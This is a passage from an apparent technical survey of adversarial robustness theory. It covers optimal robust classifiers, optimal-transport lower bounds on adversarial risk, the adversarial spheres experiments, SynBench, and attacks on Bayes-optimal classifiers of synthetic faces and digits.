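In one of their cases, the class means are 2 apart, σ = 1, the rare class has 20% of the inputs, and ε = 0.5. The Bayes-optimal rule has an ordinary error of 11.2% and an adversarial risk of 20.8%, slightly worse than never predicting the rare class. The optimal robust rule has an ordinary error of 13.7% and an adversarial risk of 18.6%. The improvement is small because most of the adversarial risk in this case comes from the overlap between the classes.

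With three classes, the best rule can change abruptly as ε grows. Dobriban and colleagues place three Gaussians in a row, with 35%, 30% and 35% of the inputs, and find that the robust rule may never predict the middle class, so that it misclassifies every input from that class even without an attack. If neighbouring means are 2 apart and σ = 1, the most accurate rule assigns the middle class a band of half-width 0.92. The half-width shrinks to about 0.88 at ε = 0.35, and just above that budget the best rule has no middle band. At ε = 0.5, dropping the class gives an adversarial risk of 34.7%, against 39.8% for the best rule that keeps it.

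### The lowest risk as a matching problem

For two equally common classes there is a formula for the lowest adversarial risk that does not mention classifiers. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) derived a version of it in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, and Pydi and Jog gave a simpler proof. Imagine pairing every input of class 1 with an input of class 2, so that each class is used up exactly. A pair costs 1 if its members are more than 2ε apart and nothing otherwise. If C(ε) is the lowest possible average cost, then

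R*(ε) = ½ (1 − C(ε)).

Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics that studies such cheapest pairings of two distributions.

One half of the proof constructs an attack. If two paired inputs are at most 2ε apart, the attacker can move both to their midpoint. The classifier gives the midpoint a single label, which is wrong for one of the two. Any classifier therefore makes at least one error on every free pair, so the adversarial risk is at least half the share of free pairs.

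The other half constructs a classifier that reaches this bound. A theorem of Strassen's says that C(ε) equals the largest value, over all regions A, of

Pr₁(A) − Pr₂(within 2ε of A).

This is the part of class 1 in A that cannot find a partner nearby. Take the best A, and answer "class 1" at every point within ε of it. Class 1 inputs inside A are then safe, because an attacker cannot take them farther than ε from A. Class 2 inputs more than 2ε from A are safe as well. The remaining inputs give a risk of at most ½(1 − C(ε)), so the two bounds meet. (If no single region attains the largest value, regions that come close to it give the same result.)

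In the narrow and wide example at ε = 0.1, at most 18.5% of narrow inputs can be paired with a wide input within 0.2, and half of that is the 9.2% in the table. The formula also determines when robustness becomes impossible. Pydi and Jog show that the lowest risk reaches 50% exactly when the two classes can be paired completely, with no pair more than 2ε apart. For two equal spherical Gaussians, shifting one class by D onto the other gives such a pairing, so the limit is ε = D/2. In the narrow and wide example, the wide class has tails that extend beyond any fixed distance from the narrow class, so the lowest risk stays below 50% at every budget.

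Any pairing, even a poor one, gives a valid lower bound. This is useful for the earlier example, where both classes have the same noise and their means differ by 6 in a noisy coordinate (standard deviation 2) and by 0.2 in a quiet one. The Bayes-optimal rule almost never errs on unaltered inputs, but an attacker with ε = 0.2 can make it err almost every time.

To see how much of this is unavoidable, suppose the attacker shifts both classes toward each other by 0.1 in the quiet coordinate and 0.173 in the noisy one, a shift of length 0.2. The quiet coordinate then carries no information, and the means differ by 5.65 in the noisy one. Even the best classifier for the shifted data errs 7.9% of the time, so no classifier can have a lower adversarial risk. A rule that uses only the noisy coordinate comes close to this minimum, with an adversarial risk of 8.1% and an ordinary error of 6.7%. A severe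 trade-off can therefore arise between equally common classes too, and the fragility of the Bayes-optimal rule is again a poor guide to how robust other rules could be.

### A matching by hand

For a finite set of points, finding the optimal pairing is a problem in graph theory. A line joins each class 1 point to every class 2 point at most 2ε away, and the problem is to choose as many lines as possible so that no point belongs to two of them. The solution is a maximum matching in a bipartite graph, which is a graph whose lines only join members of one group to members of another.

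Put four points of each class on a line and let ε = 5, so that points up to 10 apart can be paired:

- class 1: −40, −20, 0, 18
- class 2: 9, 26, 50, 70

Only three pairs are close enough: 0 with 9, 18 with 9, and 18 with 26. Pairing 18 with 9 would leave 0 and 26 without partners, so the maximum matching joins 0 with 9 and 18 with 26, two pairs out of a possible four. The cost is ½ and the lowest adversarial risk is ¼, or two errors among the eight points.

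The attacker moves the points at 0 and 9 to 4.5, and those at 18 and 26 to 22, so any classifier makes at least one error at each location. A classifier with a single threshold at 13 makes exactly two errors under attack, on the points originally at 9 and 18. A rule that switches class at 4.5, 13.5 and 22 labels all eight original points correctly, but under attack it misclassifies the four originally at 0, 9, 18 and 26, for a risk of 50%, twice that of the single threshold.

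The threshold rule and the attack agree because of Kőnig's theorem, which states that the size of a maximum matching in a bipartite graph equals the smallest number of points whose removal deletes every line. A robust rule can accept errors on those points (here 9 and 18), since all remaining points of opposite classes are more than 2ε apart.

Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, adapts an efficient matching algorithm for this purpose and interprets the resulting matching as an attack plan. The plan depends only on the data, so an attacker can prepare it without seeing the classifier, whereas a minimal perturbation depends on the classifier. The matching attack often moves inputs farther than necessary to fool a given classifier, but its average effect holds against every classifier.

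### Attacks that minimise information

*Derivation of Information-Theoretically Optimal Adversarial Attacks with Applications to Robust Machine Learning* (Yi, Mudumbai and Xu, 2020) also studies an attack that ignores the classifier, but it uses "optimal" to mean that the perturbations minimise the mutual information between the altered input and the label. Mutual information is the average number of bits that observing one quantity provides about another. For two equally common classes, it is 1 bit if the input determines the label and 0 if the input and label are independent.

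The two aims agree at the extremes, because every classifier is right 50% of the time when the input carries no information about the label. Between the extremes, the order in which attacks rank can depend on the aim. Suppose one attack makes 24% of inputs completely ambiguous and leaves the rest fully recognisable. The best classifier then errs on 12% of inputs, and 0.76 bits of information about the label remain. A second attack leaves every input with a 90% chance of belonging to one class and a 10% chance of belonging to the other. The best classifier errs on 10% of inputs and 0.53 bits remain, so the second attack removes more information but causes fewer errors.

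Minimum information therefore cannot replace R*(ε), nor does it give the distance from an input to any boundary. It suits other questions, such as how much a later system could still recover by combining evidence. Yi and colleagues find, for example, that minimising information is much harder when the receiver has several redundant copies of the signal.

### Existence and uniqueness

We have assumed so far that a best robust rule exists. For ordinary accuracy this is obvious, because the best label at one point does not depend on the labels elsewhere. Under attack, the loss at one point depends on the labels of all points within ε of it, so we cannot build the best rule one point at a time. In principle, there might be an endless sequence of better and better rules but no best one.

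In *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021) prove that an optimal classifier exists for two classes and any norm, provided that at least one class has a density. This condition comes from the corrected version of the paper, as the original contained errors. They also show that, for either class, some optimal classifier places every point with that label in a ball of radius ε that has the same label throughout. This is because an attacker can always push an input out of a region too thin to contain such a ball, so the region protects no input of its own class while exposing nearby inputs of the other class.

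Some label changes don't affect the adversarial risk, so *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) treats two optimal rules as equivalent if every rule between them is also optimal. By this definition, the best band for the narrow and wide classes is unique at every ε, and the paper gives a closed formula for its edge. For equally common Gaussians with equal variances, the halfway rule is the unique optimum until ε reaches half the distance between the means. From then on, always answering "class 1" and always answering "class 2" are both optimal.

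Some distributions also have more than one optimally robust classifier at every budget. In one of Frank's examples, inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and the probability of class 2 is ¼ to the left of zero and ¾ to the right. The most accurate classifier switches from class 1 to class 2 at zero. If ε is at most ⅓, every threshold between −ε and ε has the same adversarial risk, ¼ + ¾ε. At ε = 0.2 that is 40%, while the ordinary error ranges from 25% for the threshold at zero to 30% for those at ±0.2. A measured trade-off between accuracy and robustness could therefore depend partly on which robust optimum is chosen. Here the threshold at zero minimizes both ordinary error and adversarial risk, so there is no trade-off.

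### How far the robust boundary moves

Morris, Murray and Stinson (October 2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, prove a bound on the distance between the boundary of a robust optimum and the Bayes-optimal boundary. Within any bounded part of the input space, this distance is at most a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it may have corners. They assume that the densities of the two classes, multiplied by their priors, separate at a definite rate on either side of the Bayes boundary.

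An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order ε^(1/(d+2)) in d dimensions. For ε = 0.01 and the 49,152 values of a 128 × 128 colour image, this expression is about 0.9999, so the bound would be almost uninformative. The new exponents do not depend on the dimension, but the constants do. In the smooth case, the constant grows in proportion to d when other properties of the densities stay fixed, so the bound may still be too weak for images.

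Even in one dimension the constant can be large. In the narrow and wide example, the edge of the band moves from 0.030 to 0.130 at ε = 0.1, a shift almost exactly equal to the attacker's budget. If the two standard deviations are 1 and 1.2, then by Frank's formula the edge moves from 1.09 without an attacker to 1.78 at ε = 0.1, nearly seven times the budget. The two densities are so similar there that a small change in the balance shifts the boundary a long way.

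A classifier whose boundary is close to that of the most accurate classifier can still be much more robust. In the original example, moving the boundary by 0.1 cut the adversarial risk from 55% to 9%.

### Estimating the optimum from samples

When the matching problem can't be solved analytically, the obvious approach is to draw samples from both classes and match them by computer. Dohmatob warns that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension. For the spherical Gaussians with means 6 apart and σ = 0.5, the lowest possible risk at ε = 3 is 50% in any number of dimensions. In 49,152 dimensions, however, two random samples lie about 157 apart, even if they come from the same class. If only pairs up to 6 apart can be matched, there are no matches and the estimated risk is zero. Matchings on real image sets, discussed later, have the same problem.

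A second theorem by Morris and colleagues extends their bound to rules fitted to a finite dataset, but sample size limits this theorem too. In d dimensions, it requires up to the order of 1/ε^(3d) samples. For ε = 0.1, that is a million samples in two dimensions and 10²³⁵² for images of 28 × 28 pixels.

Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, study how the estimate varies between samples. Their general model assigns a cost to moving an input, and a fixed budget ε is one choice of cost. Under conditions on the cost and the class distributions, they prove a central limit theorem: for large samples, the estimated optimal risk is approximately Gaussian around its own average, which may differ from the true value. In the example with 49,152 dimensions, almost every sample of practical size would give an estimate of zero. A second theorem, for a smoothed version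 of the estimate, centres the Gaussian on the corresponding value for the full distribution. They also show that robust classifiers and attacks computed from samples converge to those for the full distribution as the sample grows, but convergence doesn't guarantee that a sample of practical size is enough. A known distribution with a closed-form optimum avoids the sampling problem.

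## Experiments on simple known distributions

Two concentric spheres are one of the simplest datasets for comparing trained networks with a known optimum. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues put half of the inputs on a sphere of radius 1 and half on one of radius 1.3. They draw each input by sampling a vector of n independent standard Gaussian numbers and rescaling it to one of the two lengths. The class depends only on the length. Most of their experiments use n = 500.

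No input falls between the spheres, so every boundary that separates them is Bayes-optimal. The distance to the optimal boundary therefore has no single value, but the lowest possible adversarial risk does. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, note that a threshold at length 1.15, halfway between the radii of 1 and 1.3, has zero adversarial risk against changes shorter than 0.15. At 0.15 the lowest possible risk jumps to 50%, because an attacker can then move any inner point x and its outer counterpart 1.3x to the same midpoint.

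### No errors in 20 million samples

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They used 50 million freshly drawn points for training. They then tested the network on 10 million random points from each sphere and found no errors, so its error rate is probably below one in seven million.

They still found errors with an attack that stays on the sphere. The attack starts at a random point, takes a small step that raises the network's probability for the wrong class, rescales the result to the starting point's length, and repeats. The true class stays the same because the length does. A successful attack therefore meets all three criteria described earlier.

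When the attack stopped at the first error, the mean distance from the starting point was 0.18, whereas two random points on the inner sphere are typically about 1.41 apart. The threshold at 1.15 produces no errors on the sphere.

The gap is smaller when the attacker can leave the sphere. From an inner point, the nearest point that the network assigned to the outer class was 0.08 away on average, about half the 0.15 that the best threshold allows. In this dataset, adversarial examples lie both on and off the surface that contains the data, whereas some researchers had suggested that they lie off it and had built defences on that assumption.

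The attack could also continue until it found the network's most confident mistakes. In a flat slice of the input space through the centre and one of these mistakes, the boundary was so badly distorted that the network confidently assigned some points with a length above 2 to the inner sphere. Rare errors that lie close to typical inputs appear only in high dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues could train this kind of network so that the attack found no errors only up to about 60 dimensions.

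### The best arrangement of errors

If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is largest when the errors form a spherical cap, the part of a sphere cut off by a plane. Gilmer and colleagues show this using a 1977 theorem by Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman.

In high dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere is nearly Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. A cap that holds a share μ of the sphere therefore begins at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n above the equator, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ used earlier. Random points lie near the equator, roughly half of them above and half below, so for small μ this height is also the average distance to the cap:

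average distance to the nearest error ≤ about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n.

(The paper's proof has an extra factor of √2 in the distance to the cap, but short distances on a sphere don't need it.)

With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the distance limit is 2.33/22.4, or 0.104. At an error rate of one in ten million it is about 0.23, so cutting the error rate by a factor of 100,000 little more than doubles the limit.

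The limit also shrinks as n grows, but only because the radius stays at 1. On a sphere of radius √n, where a typical coordinate has a size of about 1 in any dimension, the two limits would be 2.3 and 5.2 for every large n. Only the change per coordinate would shrink, as with the Gaussians above.

Gilmer and colleagues compared this limit with trained networks of three designs: the ReLU network above, a simpler "quadratic" network, and a ReLU network with eight layers and more than 29 million parameters. They trained each design on 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 100,000 points, and on an unlimited supply. At several stages of training, they estimated each network's error rate from 100,000 random points and its average distance from 100 attacks. At these stages, the 15 networks lie close to the limit, as they would if each network's errors formed a cap. A few seem slightly better than the limit,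 which the researchers attribute to measurement noise.

This comparison covers only networks with enough errors to count. The network with no errors in 20 million samples does worse than the limit. If its errors formed a cap at an average distance of 0.18, about one inner point in 35,000 would be an error, and the test on 10 million inner points would have found nearly 300. Its errors are much rarer than that, but they are spread out, so a point usually has one nearby.

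### A perfect classifier exists

The cap bound is a benchmark for classifiers with a given error rate. It explains why a network that gets 1% of the sphere wrong has errors close to most inputs, but not why the network makes any errors at all. Gilmer and colleagues note that their theorem reduces the question of vulnerability to the question of why a small amount of error remains. Głuch and Urbanke likewise compare their method only with classifiers that make at least as many errors as the network it starts from, not with the perfect threshold.

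The theorem in the spheres study covers only classifiers that make errors on the sphere. It therefore does not show that adversarial examples exist even for an optimal classifier, although Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the study as showing this.

Some learning methods can find a robust rule on this dataset. In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) link every pair of points less than about 1.49 apart. In high dimensions, two inner points are about 1.41 apart, an inner and an outer point 1.64, and two outer points 1.84, so the inner points form one tightly linked group and the outer points have no links. A new point joins the group if its length is below about 1.10, which makes the method a threshold on length. Garg and colleagues prove that it makes almost no errors, even when an attacker moves the new point by up to 0.0375. Their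 guarantee is for very high dimensions, and at dimension n = 500 nearly 1% of inner pairs would still be too far apart to be linked.

The nearest-neighbour rule fails because of the same distances. It gives each point the label of the closest training point, which for an outer point is usually an inner point.

Networks can also respond too little to a change in length. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) describes an experiment by Nagarajan and Kolter, who trained a network on a sample from two such spheres and then moved every training point straight onto the other sphere. This changed every point's true label, but the network's predictions stayed the same, so it misclassified the whole set. An attack that has to change the prediction would miss these errors.

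### A network whose boundary is an ellipsoid

The boundary of a ReLU network in 500 dimensions is too complicated to write down, so Gilmer and colleagues also studied the quadratic network. Each of its hidden units takes a weighted sum of the inputs and squares it. The output is the sum of these squares, multiplied by one learned number and shifted by another. After a suitable rotation of the input from x to z, the boundary is

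α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + αₙzₙ² = 1.

The decision boundary is an ellipsoid that crosses the i-th axis at a distance of 1/√αᵢ from the centre. It separates the spheres perfectly if every crossing lies between their radii, 1 and 1.3, which means that every coefficient αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. A coefficient above 1 causes errors on the inner sphere, and one below 0.59 causes errors on the outer sphere.

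When trained on an unlimited supply of fresh points, the network with 1,000 hidden units had all 500 coefficients in the right range and no errors on either sphere. When trained on a fixed set of a million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random samples, but most of its coefficients were wrong. One network trained on limited data had 394 wrong coefficients out of 500 and an estimated error rate of about 10⁻¹¹.

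Many wrong coefficients do little harm because, on the inner sphere, the left side of the equation is an average of the coefficients with weights zᵢ². A random point spreads its weight almost evenly over all 500 directions, so its predicted class depends almost entirely on the mean coefficient. An attacker looks for the rare points that put most of their weight on coefficients with the same kind of error.

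If half of the coefficients are 1.1 and the other half are 0.4, every coefficient is wrong. But their mean is 0.75, and the network misclassifies fewer than one in ten trillion random points on either sphere.

Gilmer and colleagues estimate such error rates with a Gaussian approximation. For the inner sphere it is

error ≈ Φ(−m/s), with m = Σᵢ(1 − αᵢ) and s² = 2Σᵢ(1 − αᵢ)².

They warn that the method's accuracy is uncertain for very rare errors. In the example with coefficients of 1.1 and 0.4, it gives about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ for the outer sphere, while the exact value is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The estimate of 10⁻¹¹ for the trained network is therefore rough, though the errors are certainly too rare for random testing to find.

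Training can damage even a perfect solution. Gilmer and colleagues started a quadratic network with all its coefficients in the range that gives no errors, then trained it. The average loss on test points fell, but the loss on the worst points rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps the network had adversarial errors. This happened because training minimised the average loss over random points, which a few very bad points hardly affect.

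A network too small to classify every point correctly can still make very few errors. In 2,000 dimensions, a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units has to ignore at least half of all directions, so it misclassifies points on the outer sphere that lie along them. Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rates at 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one.

### SynBench

These networks were all trained on the spheres. *SynBench* (Ko, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2022) instead gives synthetic data to large networks already trained on photographs. Such a pretrained network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and users often train only a linear classifier on these features for their own task. SynBench is meant to predict, without any data from the task, how accurate and robust such classifiers will be.

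The synthetic inputs come from two equally common Gaussian classes with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Their means are a distance s on either side of a midpoint, and s ranges from 0.1 to 5, so the optimal rule's accuracy, Φ(s), ranges from 54% to almost 100%. For the raw inputs, the optimal robust classifier is the familiar halfway plane. SynBench measures the distance from each correctly classified input to this plane and divides it by s. The average is

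1 + φ(s) / (s Φ(s)),

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. This is 1.95 when the accuracy is 70% and 1.15 when it is 90%.

Next, the pretrained network converts the same inputs into features. SynBench models the features of the two classes as Gaussians with a shared covariance matrix and finds the linear classifier that is optimal against changes of size ε to the features. It then measures the scaled distances again.

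To get a single score, SynBench sets a minimum accuracy and averages the distances over all values of s, counting a distance as zero wherever the accuracy is below the minimum. It plots this average for every minimum from a starting value, such as 70%, up to 100%. The score is the area under this curve for the features divided by the area for the raw inputs. A score near 1 means the features preserve accuracy and distance about as well as the raw inputs do, and a score of 0 means their accuracy never exceeds the starting value.

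The fall from 1.95 to 1.15 is between two different datasets and comes from dividing the average distance by s. Without that division, the distance rises from 1.02 to 1.48. Ko and colleagues describe the fall as a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but within any one of these datasets, as explained earlier, the two do not conflict as long as ε is less than s.

Ko and colleagues tested five vision transformers, networks that cut an image into square patches and process them together. All five had been trained on a large version of ImageNet, and four had been trained further on the 1,000-class version. For comparison, they trained linear classifiers on the transformers' features for CIFAR-10 images and tested them on ordinary, corrupted and attacked images. The scores in the table are for ε = 0.2 and a starting minimum of 70%.

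| Network | Parameters (millions) | SynBench score | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, 16-pixel patches | 5.7 | 0 | 81.9% | 59.1% | 98.9% |
| Base, 16-pixel patches | 86.6 | 0.37 | 95.0% | 81.2% | 80.1% |
| The same, without further training | 86.6 | 0.23 | 89.6% | 71.4% | 92.1% |
| Base, 32-pixel patches | 88.2 | 0 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 58.5% |
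| Large, 16-pixel patches | 304.3 | 0.33 | 98.0% | 90.3% | 53.2% |

The score correctly predicts that further training helps the Base network and that the Tiny network is the weakest. But it puts Base slightly ahead of Large, which is better on all three tests. The network with 32-pixel patches scores zero but is the second hardest to attack.

SynBench scores can also help in choosing how to train the linear classifier. Four of the networks scored highest at ε = 0.2, so Ko and colleagues expected adversarial training of the linear layer with that budget to help. It raised the average of the accuracies on ordinary and corrupted images by 0.5 or 0.6 percentage points for three of them and lowered it by 0.1 points for the one with 32-pixel patches. The Tiny network scored highest at ε = 0, and consistent with this, adversarial training cut its accuracy on ordinary images by almost ten points.

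These results are encouraging, but the two budgets need not match, because ε limits a change to the features in the score and a change to the image in training. The score therefore does not measure a minimal perturbation of the image. A network could turn a tiny change in pixels into a large change in features, and the SynBench score would reflect this only if it also affected the features of random inputs. *What Would Gauss Say About Representations?* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024) develops the approach further.

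### From spheres and noise to images

SynBench's inputs look like static rather than photographs, and the two classes differ only in average brightness. In a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, even the largest value of s moves each class mean by just 0.013 per pixel value, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Ignoring that difference may be reasonable for a network trained on photographs, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that its features are fragile on real images.

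The sphere experiments give stronger evidence about training because the researchers trained and tested the networks on the same distribution. They show that a network can pass a very large random test and still have errors near typical inputs, even when a simple rule would make no errors. But these networks did not have to recognise shapes or textures, and the cap bound depends on the sphere's geometry. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such bounds as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robustness on real images is impossible. Later researchers extended the argument to images from generative models.

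Gilmer and colleagues tested how far their bound applies to MNIST digits. They looked for a flat cut that puts 1% of the images on one side and is as far as possible from the rest. They found one with an average distance of 6.59 along the direction in which the digits vary most. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had an average distance to the nearest error of 1.3. For a published robust network with an error rate of 1.4%, the estimate was 5.0, though a better attack might lower it. A classifier could therefore have about as many errors as the ordinary network but keep them much farther from most digits. On the sphere, networks with measurable error rates were already close to the limit. The sphere varies equally in every direction, so a cut in any direction works equally well, while most of the variation in the 784-pixel digits lies in about 100 directions.

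## Experiments on synthetic faces and digits

Images from a known distribution can look much more like photographs than Gaussian noise does. Richardson and Weiss generated faces and handwritten digits from mixtures of factor analyzers, computed the Bayes-optimal classifier for each dataset, and attacked both it and trained classifiers. In all 15 of their two-class tasks, an ordinary convolutional network (CNN) reached almost perfect accuracy, but it took smaller changes to flip its decisions than to flip the optimal classifier's.

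### From photographs to a known distribution

CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits with labels for attributes such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses". Richardson and Weiss split it by one attribute, fitted a separate mixture to each part, and drew new training and test images from the two mixtures. Comparing the two densities at a new image gives its optimal label because the new images come exactly from these mixtures, even though the mixtures only approximate the original portraits.

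They made twelve face tasks this way and three digit tasks from MNIST: 0 against 6, 2 against 7, and 4 against 5. Each face mixture has one component for every 1,000 portraits in its class, with ten factors per component. Each digit mixture has 25 components with six factors each.

In *On GANs and GMMs*, Richardson and Weiss (2018) developed the fitting method and tested how well it captures the variety of real faces. They sorted portraits into 100 clusters of similar images, then compared the share of training portraits in each cluster with the share of generated images. The shares differed significantly in 21% of the clusters for the mixture, and in 42% to 94% for four generative adversarial networks, which produce sharper images. Even for real portraits held out of training, the shares differed in 12% of the clusters, so the mixture did fairly well by this test, although its faces are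 blurry.

The synthetic tasks are easier than the real ones, though. The optimal classifier is almost always right on all of them, whereas a CNN trained and tested on real portraits recognises smiles with about 89% accuracy. When Richardson and Weiss trained CNNs on synthetic faces and tested them on real ones, accuracy was about five points lower than after training on real faces. The mixtures seem to keep most of the information that separates the classes, but few of the ambiguous cases.

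### Making the optimal classifier robust or fragile

In the symmetric version of each dataset, Richardson and Weiss replaced all the fitted noise levels with σ = 0.01, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Equal noise is the main condition of their theorem on robust mixtures. The original fitting method let the noise differ between pixels because some, such as those in the background, vary more than others.

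In the asymmetric version, each class has one extra "outlier" component, with σ = 0.5 in every direction. Samples from this component look like heavy static over a faint average image. The two outlier means lie on opposite sides of the dataset's overall mean, along a direction in which the images vary relatively little.

Because of this offset, an image that moves far enough from its own sheet gets the label of the class whose outlier mean is nearer. If the outliers had the same mean and weight, they would add equally to both densities and could not change which one is larger.

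A rough calculation gives the distance it has to move. An image with n pixel values normally lies about σ√n from its sheet. The density of its own component falls below that of an outlier when this distance reaches about

σ √(2n log(0.5/σ)),

which is 2.8 times the normal distance if σ = 0.01. For a digit with 784 pixels, the distance has to grow from 0.28 to 0.78. An attacker can achieve this with a change of length 0.5, simply by amplifying the noise that is already in the image. This agrees with the measured value for 0 against 6 in the table, which lists the mean ℓ2 length of the changes that flipped the optimal classifier.

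| Task | Symmetric version | Asymmetric version |
|---|---|---|
| Male/female | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Smiling/not smiling | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| Digits 0/6 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

For a colour face of 64 × 64 pixels, the size used in the 2018 study, the same formula gives about 2.0, more than twice the measured values. This may be because the asymmetric face models kept their fitted noise levels and some directions had noise far below 0.01. The paper mentions fixing the noise only for the symmetric version. If the asymmetric models did keep their fitted noise, the two versions differ in their noise levels as well as their outliers.

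Richardson and Weiss found that the altered faces were almost indistinguishable from the originals when the mean perturbation length was below 1.5, and the vast majority of pixel values had changed by less than 5/255. When the mean length was around 3, the faces looked quite different. Fooling the optimal classifier therefore takes an obvious change in the symmetric version, whereas a barely visible change is enough in the asymmetric version.

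The figure of 3.3 for the symmetric male/female task is only slightly above the rough theoretical lower bound of 3.1 given earlier (half the mean distance to the nearest sheet of the other class), so the search probably didn't miss a much shorter attack. Richardson and Weiss report that distances and attacks also agree on the other symmetric datasets.

These distances also explain the near-perfect accuracy. A distance of 3.1 to the boundary is 310 times the standard deviation of the pixel noise, so random noise practically never moves an image across it.

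### Two noisy faces

Before turning to the mixtures, Richardson and Weiss trained a CNN on the two-photograph example described earlier, in which each class is a single face with random noise added and the optimal classifier is robust. The CNN was vulnerable to small changes. They show this with sample images but give no mean perturbation lengths, so the size of the gap between the CNN and the optimal classifier is unclear. The need to learn a curved boundary or cope with variation in pose and lighting can't explain the vulnerability, because the task required neither, and a simple linear rule would have been both accurate and robust.

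### Trained classifiers on the symmetric datasets

For the main experiment, Richardson and Weiss trained three kinds of classifier on the symmetric datasets. One was a CNN, a standard test network from CleverHans, a software library for adversarial attacks. The other two were support vector machines (SVMs), which fit the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest training points.

A linear SVM uses a flat boundary. An SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel can use a curved one. It computes the score

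f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

and labels x by its sign. Each xᵢ is a training image with label yᵢ = +1 or −1, and training sets the weights αᵢ and the constant b. The exponential term measures how similar x is to the training image, and a larger γ makes this similarity fade faster with distance.

The attacker could make changes of any size. The table gives the mean ℓ2 length of the changes for five of the tasks.

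| Task | Optimal classifier | CNN | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0/6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4/5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

On the three face tasks, flipping the optimal classifier's decision takes a perturbation almost four times as large as flipping the CNN's. The ratio is much smaller for digits, at 1.6 for 0 against 6 and 1.4 for 4 against 5. The 1.5 standard also does not reveal the CNN's weakness on faces.

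The linear SVM is even easier to fool than the CNN, although its test accuracy is 100% on every task. Training already selects the flat boundary with the widest gap between the classes, so the SVM's fragility comes mainly from being limited to flat boundaries when the optimal one is curved.

Accuracy does not reveal the CNN's vulnerability either, because no feasible accuracy test could distinguish its boundary from the optimal one. A boundary 0.86 from an image is 86 standard deviations of the pixel noise away. The noise in a 64 × 64 colour face has a total length of about 1.1, longer than the attack, but it points in a random direction and so does not cause errors. Many boundaries classify these data almost perfectly, and training produced one that is much closer to the images than necessary.

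On the concentric spheres, attackers could find errors without leaving the surface that contains the data. Richardson and Weiss state that all the adversarial images for these datasets lie off the sheets. With noise of only 0.01, a change of 0.86 away from a sheet reaches a region with no training images.

### More images, larger networks and adversarial training

A shortage of training data is one possible cause. Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2018 that learning a robust classifier can take more examples than learning an accurate one. A known distribution makes this easy to test because it supplies unlimited new images. Richardson and Weiss increased the number of training images to a million on five of the face tasks and found no significant improvement in robustness, though a still larger number might help.

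Varying the network's width from 4 to 32 filters in the first layer, or its depth from about 10 to 20 layers, also didn't make it more robust. Longer training made no difference either.

Richardson and Weiss trained CNNs adversarially with TRADES, a method that had won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 entries. TRADES adds a penalty to the training objective for predictions that change under attack, weighted by a parameter β. Of the three values of β they tried (2, 5 and 10), only one produced a robust CNN, and that network was significantly less accurate than either the optimal classifier or the RBF SVM.

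The optimal classifier here is both accurate and robust, so the loss of accuracy must come from the training method, the network or the settings. On real photographs, where the distribution is unknown, one could not rule out that robustness makes such a loss unavoidable. The result covers only one defence with three settings, and better tuning might have reduced the loss.

### How much the attacks can miss

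All of these lengths come from attacks, so they are upper bounds on the smallest change that causes misclassification. Richardson and Weiss attacked the CNN with the Carlini–Wagner method, which minimises a weighted sum of the change's length and a term that rewards misclassification. They ran 500 steps at a time and adjusted the weight with a short search.

The Carlini–Wagner runs used the CleverHans implementation, and the choice of software can affect how well an attack performs. *AttackBench* (2024) compared versions of the same attacks in different libraries and scored them on how close they came to the best known result. One attack scored 90.9% in its original code and 26% in another library. If the Carlini–Wagner runs missed smaller perturbations in the same way, the CNN is even more fragile than the table suggests.

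For the optimal classifier, the distances between sheets rule out a large overestimate. The two main columns of the table are therefore fairly secure.

The RBF SVM has no comparable lower bound. Richardson and Weiss attacked it with the same kind of gradient search they used on the optimal classifier, and the Carlini–Wagner method they used for some checks also follows gradients. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, show why gradient attacks may not be enough. When γ is large, similarity fades so quickly with distance that the SVM's score is almost flat between training images, and the gradient there is tiny and can even point away from the boundary. Similarly, *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports that vanishing gradients make a simple gradient attack a poor way to measure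 distance to a neural network's decision boundary.

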